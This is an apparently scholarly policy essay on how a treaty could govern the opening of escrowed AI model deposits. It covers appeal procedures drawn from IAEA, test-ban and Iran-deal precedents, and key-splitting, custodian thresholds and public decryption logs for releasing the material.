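Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, warn that a formal request for clarification creates "a very public stage" that states could misuse, partly because the council must tell every member the question and the answer. They think that governments build confidence more easily in private. A might willingly show B one entry from its calendar of training activity, but not if every other rival would see it too. A deposit treaty should therefore let the two states begin talks in private, with a deadline so that A cannot prolong them.

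### A hearing without a vote

Under the Test-Ban Treaty, both sides may also speak, but not vote, in the council's later debates, such as one on whether to prolong the inspection. The IAEA's model for nuclear safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), gives states a similar right. A state can ask the agency's board to consider any question about how to interpret or apply its agreement, and the board must invite it to the discussion. According to Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*, the negotiators' main concern in this clause was that states without a seat on the board could take part.

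A hearing is of little use to an inspected state that does not know what it is accused of. The accusing state may have good reason to hide an informant's name, but the inspected state must at least learn which training run is in dispute and what its accuser thinks happened. Otherwise it can offer only a general denial.

A may also object to particular people. The IAEA needs a state's consent to the inspectors it sends there, and if a state keeps refusing them, the board can take up the matter. The draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires both the inspected state and the accuser to approve the inspection team, from lists prepared in advance. In a sealed test, A's right to object would apply to the engineers who operate the protected computer. A should have to object when the custodian draws up the list, because otherwise it could block the test by rejecting one engineer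 after another during a dispute.

### Limiting what the custodian opens

The Test-Ban Treaty has managed-access rules much like those for chemical inspections, and it expressly forbids the inspected state from using them to conceal a violation.

In a sealed test, the limits are in the program, so A's engineers need to read it before it runs. A small difference in the program can greatly change how much B learns. A program that repeats 30 stretches of A's training and reports on each one gives B 30 yes-or-no answers, while one that reports only whether all 30 matched gives B one. A should be able to insist on the second version unless B can show why it needs more.

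The IAEA's model has another limit that could protect training code. A state that considers a nuclear facility's design particularly sensitive can ask the agency to study the documents on the state's own premises, where they stay available for further examination. A could likewise keep its training code on its own premises and let an inspector check the file there against the published commitment. No copy would leave the country, though the inspector might still remember a valuable idea.

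### The 24-day procedure in the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal with Iran put explanation, negotiation and a vote into one procedure for sites that Iran had not declared. The text, in the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), let the IAEA start the procedure. The agency had to tell Iran the basis for its concern and ask for clarification, a stage with no deadline. If the answer did not resolve the concern, the agency could request access, with its reasons in writing, and the clock started:

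14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days

Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access or on another way to settle the question, which Iran could propose. If they failed, a commission of the deal's participants had up to seven days to advise on what Iran had to do, and Iran then had three days to do it.

The commission had eight members, one for each participant, including Iran and the European Union. It could act by consensus or with five votes. *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required it to meet within three days of a request and keep its work confidential, but set no quorum. Iran could vote on its own case but could not block a decision. NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal* points out that the Americans and Europeans had five votes if they voted together.

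That majority disappeared when the United States left the deal in 2018. The deal fixed the threshold at five votes, and the remaining Western participants had only four, so they would have needed a vote from Iran, Russia or China. A deposit treaty should define its threshold as a share of the members entitled to vote, so that one departure cannot disable the procedure. It should also specify what happens if the vote fails, which the deal's access clauses did not.

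The 24-day period limited delay, since the IAEA's ordinary rules set no deadline for resolving a dispute over access to a suspect site. But it could also give a violator more than three weeks to clean a building. The same wait would not weaken the evidence in a sealed deposit, because A cannot alter the contents.

As long as A must preserve outside records from the day of the request, the main risk of delay is that A keeps using a forbidden model.

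### Should an appeal halt the opening?

The treaty must settle whether A's appeal has suspensive effect or whether the custodian may go ahead before the ruling.

Under paragraph 18 of the IAEA's model for nuclear safeguards agreements, the board may decide that some action by a state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The state must then act without delay, even if it has already begun a formal dispute.

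Under paragraph 22, most other disputes go to three arbitrators. The state and the agency each name one, and those two choose the chair. If a place is still empty after 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill it. Any decision needs the agreement of two arbitrators and binds both sides.

Arbitrators may not review the board's most serious decisions: a finding under paragraph 19 that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, and any action based on that finding. Before acting, the board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Fisher and Mayhew explain that the negotiators debated the exception to arbitration and adopted it to protect the board's power to judge violations.

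Nobody has ever used the arbitration clause. The IAEA has reported six states to the Security Council, including North Korea after it refused a special inspection, and Fisher and Mayhew conclude that none of the six could have gone to arbitration. They would keep the clause for other disputes, such as prolonged obstruction of inspectors, but expect any use of it to be highly political. If a state won a case against the agency, the agency's credibility would suffer and other states might bring baseless claims.

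The Test-Ban Treaty gives an inspected state even less recourse. A dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent, so B could block A's case by refusing. The council may ask the court for an advisory opinion only if the UN General Assembly authorises it. The article on disputes is also "without prejudice" to the article on inspections, which most naturally means that the inspection deadlines keep running during a dispute.

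These rules make sense for sites, where evidence can disappear. For a deposit, the treaty can weigh the harm that an appeal might prevent against the cost of waiting. Let *w* be the chance that the appeal succeeds, *L* the loss it would then prevent, *p* the probability that A is a violator, and *D* the daily cost of leaving a violator alone. Waiting *t* days for a ruling is worthwhile if

*w* × *L* > *p* × *D* × *t*

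The table uses the losses and probabilities from the worked example on evidence, and assumes that one appeal in ten succeeds. *D* is 0.05 while A keeps running the disputed model and 0.005 if A switches it off.

| Opening | *L* | *p* | Longest worthwhile wait, model running | Longest worthwhile wait, model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | 1 | 30% | 7 days | 67 days |
| Readable copy, low estimate of loss | 4 | 95% | 8 days | 84 days |
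| Readable copy, high estimate of loss | 50 | 95% | 105 days | Almost 3 years |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest a workable bargain. A could keep its model running and get a ruling within a week, or switch it off and get a full hearing. An appeal against the release of a readable copy should always halt the release, and A should have to switch the model off while it waits for the ruling. An innocent state would then want a quick ruling, and a violator would gain much less by appealing only to cause delay.

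A week is enough for arbitration only if the arbitrators are already in place. Under the IAEA's procedure, choosing them could take more than 60 days. A deposit treaty would therefore need a standing panel. It would also need a rule for missed deadlines, which should let a sealed test go ahead but keep a readable copy sealed.

The treaty must also define what the arbitrators may review. For a sealed test, they should decide only whether the council followed the rules, whether the test is on the agreed list and whether the program reveals more than it should. If they could also reconsider the evidence, every appeal would repeat the council's debate, and three people could overrule dozens of governments. For the release of a copy, the arbitrators should review the evidence as well, because a mistake by the council could not be undone. The IAEA's arrangement does the opposite and keeps its board's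 gravest findings away from arbitrators, but those findings can be corrected later.

### How software companies handle the same dispute

Commercial escrow contracts resemble a deposit of model material more closely than inspection treaties do, in that they deal with files. They also give the depositor much more protection. Under SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000), the Global Name Registry deposits source code with SourceFile, the escrow agent. A customer can claim the code if, for example, the depositor stops doing business in the ordinary way. SourceFile sends the claim to the depositor and waits 30 days. If the depositor does not reply, SourceFile gives the customer a copy.

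The depositor can stop the release of its code by sending a letter, called a contrary instruction, stating that the event triggering the release never happened or that the depositor has fixed the problem. It does not have to supply evidence. The escrow agent, SourceFile, must then keep the code sealed until both companies agree, or until five business days after it receives a court order or an arbitrator's final decision. Law Insider's *Contrary Instructions* quotes a clause used by another escrow agent, Iron Mountain, that gives the depositor only ten business days to object.

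The arrangement suits software because a depositor that has failed will often not object, and the material is then released. If a treaty copied the clause, A would send a contrary instruction every time, because a government accused by a rival will always object. Every request would then go to arbitration, including requests for tests that reveal almost nothing.

Companies also have courts that can compel both sides to appear, and SourceFile may hand the whole dispute to one. B and A have no such court unless both accept one. The contrary instruction is therefore a poor model for sealed tests. It is a good model for releasing a readable copy, which should be rare and should wait for arbitrators anyway.

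### Commenting on the findings

After a test-ban inspection, the Director-General shows the inspected state a draft of the report. The state has 48 hours to comment and to point out information that is unrelated to the inspection and should not circulate. The Director-General must accept its changes wherever possible and attach its comments to the final version.

The report on a sealed test may contain only the word "match" or "no match", so there is nothing to remove from it. A's comments matter when the test fails. A might argue that the custodian's chips round numbers differently from the ones A trained on, and ask for another test on the original type of chip, with new random stretches.

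Allowing one repeat test would protect compliant states well. In the earlier example, the test wrongly failed 2% of them. If the errors are independent, a compliant state would fail both tests only once in 2,500 cases (0.02²). However, about four of the 36 violators that failed the first test would pass the second, so a state that fails one test and passes the other should take a third rather than be cleared. Repeating the test on the same unsuitable chips would not help, because the same error would occur again.

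### What a remedy can repair

If an opening was a sealed test and the arbitrators later rule that it broke the treaty, the council can withdraw the finding, lift any measures based on it and tell every member why. That repairs most of the damage, because the main harm was to A's reputation.

If B has received a readable copy, A's first claim would be for money. Under the IAEA's model agreement, claims for damage between a state and the agency are settled under international law. But a treaty body may not be able to pay. A loss of €1 billion would equal about 12 years of the chemical weapons organisation's budget. SourceFile's contract excludes liability for lost profits and bars claims after a year, and a custodian would probably want similar protection. The treaty should therefore make its members jointly responsible for compensation, whatever penalty B pays for abuse.

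A would also have to prove its loss, perhaps by showing that B's developers had used A's methods. The best evidence might be in B's deposit, which a sealed test could compare with A's. B could avoid this comparison by leaving the relevant model out of its deposit.

The arbitrators could order B to destroy its copies. SourceFile's customers accept a similar duty once their rights to the software end, and a company that breaks it risks a lawsuit. But nobody could check that B had obeyed. Even if it had, B's engineers would still remember what they had read, and any model trained on the outputs of A's model would remain after B deleted A's weights.

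If the opening exposed a key that also protects other files, the custodian can re-encrypt those files with a new key. This protects them only from people who have not already copied the earlier encrypted versions, which the old key will still open. It does not help with the file that B has already read.

### State A's timetable

Suppose that B requests a sealed test of A's training records under a treaty that combines these rules, and that A keeps its model running.

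| Day | Step | What A can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B files its request, and A must preserve all related records | Begin private talks with B |
| 5 | Deadline for A's explanation | Offer a smaller opening instead |
| 7 | Council debates and votes | Speak but not vote |
| 8 | Deadline for an appeal | Challenge the program or the procedure |
| 13 | Deadline for the arbitrators' ruling | – |
| 14 | Custodian runs the test | Check that the program is the approved one |
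| 16 | Deadline for comments on the draft report | Ask for a repeat |
| 17 | Custodian repeats the test if A has asked | – |
| 18 | Final report goes to all members | Attach its comments |

On day 5, A explains that it used its chips to answer customers' questions throughout the 19 disputed days, and it opens the calendar entry for the thirtieth day. The entry supports A's account, but A wrote it, so B does not withdraw. The council approves the test on day 7.

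A appeals because the program would report on each of the 30 stretches separately. On day 13, the arbitrators agree with A and limit the report to a single answer. They do not consider whether B's evidence was good enough. The appeal delays the test by less than a week.

The test fails on day 14. A blames the chips, and on day 17 the custodian repeats the test on the type of chip that A used. If A passes, the custodian runs a third test, and the final report waits for it. If A fails again, B may ask to read the training code or to receive a copy of the weights. Either would be a new request, with a new vote and a new right to appeal. If B asks for the weights and A appeals, A must switch the model off, and the custodian must keep the file sealed until the arbitrators have ruled.

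## Making the keys follow the decision

The timetable for State A's appeal assumed that the custodian would do whatever the council and the arbitrators decided. But the people who hold the decryption key to the escrowed material could block a lawful opening by refusing to use it, or conspire to open the deposit without any decision. Cryptography can determine how many of them it would take to do either, though it cannot make them honest.

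### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's secret sharing uses geometry instead of the locks. To let any two of three custodians recover a key, A can choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at the key and give each custodian a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two custodians can then work out the line and find the key, but one can't do it alone because any number of lines pass through a single point.

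Suppose the key is 7 and A picks a slope of 5 at random. The arithmetic wraps around at 17, as a clock's does at 12, so every result lies between 0 and 16:

*q*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* (mod 17)

The first custodian's key share is *q*(1) = 12. The second gets *q*(2) = 0, because 17 wraps around to 0, and the third gets *q*(3) = 5. If the first two combine their shares, they can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step, since 12 plus 5 wraps around to 0. Going back one step from 12 gives the key, 7.

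Acting alone, the first custodian knows only that the key and the slope add up to 12. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible keys, and A chose the slope at random, so all 17 keys remain equally likely however much computing power the custodian has. For a real 256-bit key, A would replace 17 with a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶.

If recovery should take *k* custodians out of *n*, A uses a curve with *k* − 1 random coefficients:

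*q*(*x*) = key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Any *k* points determine the curve and therefore the key, but someone with only *k* − 1 points learns nothing about the key. Each share is about the same size as the key, so A can encrypt the 140-gigabyte weights file once and split only the key.

A could also cheat by handing out shares that cannot decrypt the file. To check for this, the custodians should combine their shares inside a protected computer on the day of the deposit, decrypt a sample and erase the key. Shamir describes a similar device for signing company cheques. It rebuilds the signing key from three executives' cards and later destroys it.

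In a sealed test, too, the key shares should be combined only inside the protected computer, because anyone who rebuilt the key elsewhere could read everything it protects. A should also use separate keys for its calendar entries, training records, code and weights, so that an order to test the records cannot expose the weights.

### Matching the shares to a vote

Some people can hold more shares than others. In Shamir's example, a company's president has three shares, each vice-president has two, and each other executive has one. Signing requires three shares, so the president can sign alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and three of the other executives can sign together.

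A treaty could give the shares directly to council members. For example, a 15-member council that includes both A and B might approve a sealed test by a majority of the 13 uninvolved members. A does not know in advance who will accuse it, so it cannot leave the accuser out when it distributes the shares. But it can give one share to each of the other 14 members and require eight. B will certainly contribute its own share, so it needs seven of the other 13, which is a majority. An accuser without a seat would need eight of 14, also a majority.

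The rule can also require approval from each of several named groups. Suppose releasing a readable copy requires 12 of those 14 members and two of three arbitrators. A picks two random-looking numbers that add up to the key. It splits the first among the council members with a threshold of 12 and the second among the arbitrators with a threshold of two, so neither group can recover the key without the other.

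Elections complicate this arrangement because new members need shares and old members should lose theirs. Shamir points out that drawing a new curve through the same key produces new shares that do not combine with the old ones. However, eight former members who keep their old shares can still recover the key together.

Council members could instead vote with digital signatures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes AI chips that enforce a treaty's rules and accept new ones only if all participants, or a large fraction of them, have signed. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes signatures from some key states or a large majority of all participating states. These designs are for changing the rules on chips, but a custodian's computer could count signatures approving an opening in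 the same way. It could ignore votes from A and B, apply a different threshold to each kind of opening, and update its list of voters after an election.

If one computer held the whole key, anyone who broke into it could open the material without a vote. It would be safer to split the key into shares held by several custodians. Council members would sign their votes, and each custodian would check the signatures before contributing its share.

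### Choosing the number of custodians

With three custodians, the treaty could require all three shares or any two. Suppose that each custodian is available 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of recovering the key on a given day is

3-of-3: 0.95³ ≈ 85.7%

2-of-3: 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 99.3%

Now suppose that each custodian also has a 5% chance of being corrupt. An improper opening requires three corrupt custodians under the first rule and two under the second:

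3-of-3: 0.05³ = 0.0125%

2-of-3: 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.725%

The 2-of-3 rule nearly eliminates failed openings but makes improper openings 58 times as likely. A treaty can do better on both measures by using more custodians.

| Shares needed | Chance of recovering the key | Chance of an improper opening |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 0.0125% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 0.725% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.116% |
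| 5 of 7 | 99.6% | 0.0006% |

These figures depend on the custodians failing independently. If there is a 1% chance that one spy agency has penetrated all seven, the chance of an improper opening is at least 1%, whatever the threshold. Refusals are not independent either. Three custodians from countries allied with A may all refuse on the same day, which would keep the deposit sealed under a 5-of-7 rule.

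Losing a share is more serious than having a custodian temporarily unavailable, since the custodian may return and find the deposit unchanged. Under the 3-of-3 rule, one lost share makes the key permanently unrecoverable, but under the 2-of-3 rule the two remaining custodians can rebuild the key in the protected computer and issue new shares. If each share has a 1% chance of being lost every year and nobody replaces lost shares, the chance that the key is still recoverable after 20 years is about 55% under the 3-of-3 rule and 91% under the 2-of-3 rule.

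### The cryptographers who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research used a 3-of-3 rule for its 2025 leadership election. *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) reports that members voted online through a system called Helios, and that three trustees each held part of the key to the result. All three parts were needed, so that no two trustees could secretly read individual votes. Two trustees supplied their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his.

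The association cancelled the election and held a new one from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voters. It changed the rule to 2-of-3 and gave trustees clearer written procedures. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

Schneier (2025) also reported the new threshold in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. One reader commented that any two trustees could now collude, and another recommended five trustees and a threshold of three. In Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem*, Helios creator Ben Adida called managing secret keys the hardest part, even for the world's best cryptographers.

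The association could recover from its mistake because its members were willing to vote again. A treaty body could likewise ask A to deposit its files again, and the published commitment would show whether the files were the same. But if A had broken the treaty, it could claim that it no longer had them. Custodians should therefore prove regularly, perhaps every month, that they still have working shares.

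The same problem arises if A keeps the encrypted files at home and deposits only the key. The custodians then cannot open anything improperly without A's files, but A can block a lawful decision by deleting those files. The custodians should therefore also hold the encrypted files for any evidence that the council may need against A's wishes.

### When silence should open the deposit

Key shares suit an approval vote, because the deposit stays sealed until enough holders act. A blocking vote is harder to encode with key shares, because the deposit should open when the holders do nothing.

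One apparent solution is to convert the blocking vote into an approval vote. On the chemical weapons council, nine of the 39 uninvolved members can let an inspection proceed by not voting to block it, so a treaty could give each of the 39 a share and set the threshold at nine. If every member that did not want to block the opening contributed its share, the result would be the same as under the blocking vote.

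But those nine governments would then have to act against A, which they can avoid under a blocking vote. In the vote on Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories, the abstentions alone would have been enough to keep the investigation from being blocked under the chemical weapons rule. If two uninvolved governments had needed to hand over shares, China would probably have been the only one to do so, and nothing would have been opened.

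The treaty could instead give the custodians standing orders. In the running example, B files its request at eight on a Monday morning. Each custodian must contribute its share at eight that evening unless it has received 31 valid signatures to block the test. The test then requires no action from the abstaining governments, though the custodians must still contribute their shares.

Someone who wanted the deposit opened could cut a custodian's internet connection so that the blocking votes never arrived. To prevent this, the custodian could wait for an official notice that the vote to block had failed. But the official who issues the notice could then keep the deposit sealed by not sending it, so the treaty should let the custodian accept notice from any of several independent offices.

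The custodians could also load their shares into the protected computer on Monday morning. The computer would wait until eight in the evening and then run the test unless it received 31 signatures to block it. A custodian that disliked the outcome of the vote could no longer withhold its share. But for the 12 hours before anyone knew whether the test would go ahead, the computer would be able to reconstruct the key, and a break-in could expose it.

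Timed-release encryption would not need the custodians. As *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022) explains, the sender chooses how many computing steps the recipient must complete before reading the file. B could receive the encrypted file on Monday morning and finish decrypting it that evening. However, a faster computer might finish early, and the council could not cancel the release. *Keyless secrecy against bounded adversaries* (2026) explains that no conventional scheme can take such a file back, because the recipient can copy it, return the original and decrypt the copy later.

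Quantum physics offers a way around this, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. *Certified Everlasting Functional Encryption* (2022) credits Unruh with introducing revocable timed-release encryption, in which the sender can withdraw quantum data before the deadline. If the withdrawal succeeds, the recipient cannot learn the contents even with unlimited computing power. But the recipient would have to keep fragile quantum data intact until the deadline, which makes the method impractical for a treaty drafted today.

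For now, a release that the council can cancel has to depend on people or machines that both sides trust. *Self-Expiring Data Capsule using Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes a scheme in which participants hold shares of a secret and a program on a blockchain rewards them for releasing their shares on time. A treaty could also pay its custodians to act on time, but A could offer them far more to delay. Standing orders with a threshold such as 5-of-7 would protect better, because A would have to win over three custodians to delay the release.

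### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government decrypt them during a lawful wiretap. The system divided the keys between two custodians, who would release them on request. This was a domestic scheme for listening to private conversations, so it applies to a treaty only by analogy.

Each chip had its own 80-bit key. Denning and Smid explain in *Key Escrowing Today* that the key was the "exclusive or" of two components, which combines them bit by bit so that one component alone reveals nothing about the key. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), one component of each key went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other to the Treasury's Automated Systems Division.

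A 2-of-2 rule fails if either custodian loses its component, so each agency kept four copies across two sites. Opening a safe took two officers. They carried the components to the wiretap site by hand, and a special computer combined them there without displaying the key. The designers wanted a later, automated version to let investigators decrypt calls within two hours of a valid request.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) required the investigating agency or the attorney general's office to certify that it had legal authority for a federal criminal wiretap, and to state the source and end date of that authority. It also had to identify the chip, and the machine that would decrypt the calls. On receiving this certification, each custodian "shall release" its key component. If the certification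 came from an investigating agency, a government lawyer had to confirm it as soon as practicable afterwards, but the text did not require custodians to wait for that confirmation.

The duty to release dealt with the risk that a custodian would refuse. It did less to prevent an improper opening, because the procedures did not require the custodians to examine the court order, and both were agencies in the same executive branch as the federal investigators. A treaty should impose a similar duty but require each custodian to check the council's signatures itself. It should also choose custodians that do not answer to the same government.

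The investigators had to give up the ability to decrypt calls by the time the surveillance ended, and could not keep the key components. The Justice Department was to check that they complied. But a person whose calls had been decrypted could not use a breach of these procedures to challenge the evidence. Under a deposit treaty, the council should disregard the result of any opening made without a valid decision. That would remove the incentive to break the rules to win a case, though not the incentive to steal the weights.

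The researcher Matt Blaze found a different weakness in an early prototype of a related card. Each encrypted message carried a field that let the government find the key, and a 16-bit check protected this field. A user could try about 65,000 values, which would take an estimated 42 minutes, to find a false field that passed the check but was useless to the government. Denning and Smid replied that the attack was impractical for live telephone calls and that the final cards would limit failed attempts. A custodian of AI material faces a similar risk if it checks only a deposit's format, which is another reason to decrypt a sample.

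Denning and Smid reported in September 1994 that the custodians had not yet released any operational key components. NIST withdrew the system's official specification, the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), as obsolete in October 2015.

### A public log of openings

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* warns that someone who steals a key from an escrow system may be able to use it without leaving a trace. Several researchers have proposed a public log that would make secret use much harder. In *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, Kleppmann (2021) suggested that communications companies record in such a log every law enforcement intercept order they receive.

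Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, compares the idea to a sealed envelope containing his plans for the evening, which he used to leave for his parents when he went out as a teenager. They could open it if he failed to come home, but he would see if they had opened it.

In Ryan's design, the decryption key never leaves a small device. Anyone who wants to decrypt a file must first enter a request in a public log. The log is a tree of commitments like the one proposed for North Korea's declaration, and it can only grow. The device stores the root of the last version it received. Before decrypting anything, it requires one proof that the request is in the log and another that the new version contains everything in the old one. With a million entries, the first proof needs only about 20 short codes.

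Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, split the key among several automated trustees, each of which makes these checks before using its share. They used software for analysing security protocols to prove that if a secret leaks and its owner can read and verify the log, the owner will find the decryption request there. The proof assumes that the trustees follow the rules. If the owner cannot access the log, or its contents are inconsistent, Cheval and colleagues advise the owner to assume that the secret has been decrypted.

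For B's request, the log would hold the request, the council's signed votes and any ruling by the arbitrators. Each custodian's device would contribute its share only after finding the required entries. A could watch the log and would know something was wrong if a request appeared without the votes to support it.

A dishonest log keeper could show the custodians one version of the log and show A another that omits B's request. Ryan's remedy is for the device to regularly sign the root it has stored together with a new value nobody could have predicted, such as the date and a stock exchange's closing figure. A can then check that its own version leads to the same root.

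The device itself could contain a back door. Ryan suggests that an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect might build it jointly. The United States and China might not trust any coalition, but another solution is a 3-of-5 rule in which no manufacturer supplies more than two of the five devices. A back door in one company's products could not then open the deposit, and a fault in them could not keep it sealed.

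The log can also support a blocking vote, in which members would post their votes to block and each custodian would count them at the deadline. To check that the log had not been cut short, the custodian would require a version dated after the deadline. Members should also send their votes directly to the custodians, in case the log keeper refused to add them. Several organisations should keep copies of the log so that none of them could stall the procedure by shutting down.

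Publishing every request immediately could embarrass an innocent state or expose an informant. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses a similar problem with secret American surveillance orders. In its system, officials publish a cryptographic commitment to each order when they issue it, and can reveal the order later. A treaty could publish a commitment to B's request on the first day, show the request to A and the council, and release the text with the final report. The public could then check that nobody had rewritten the request after seeing the test result.

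Ryan acknowledges that the log does not determine who may request a decryption, in what circumstances, or how the recipient should treat the contents. The log also records only openings that go through the devices. If enough custodians extracted their shares and combined them on another computer, no entry would appear. If B received a readable copy through an authorised release, the log would show that B had received the weights but not how many more copies B had made.
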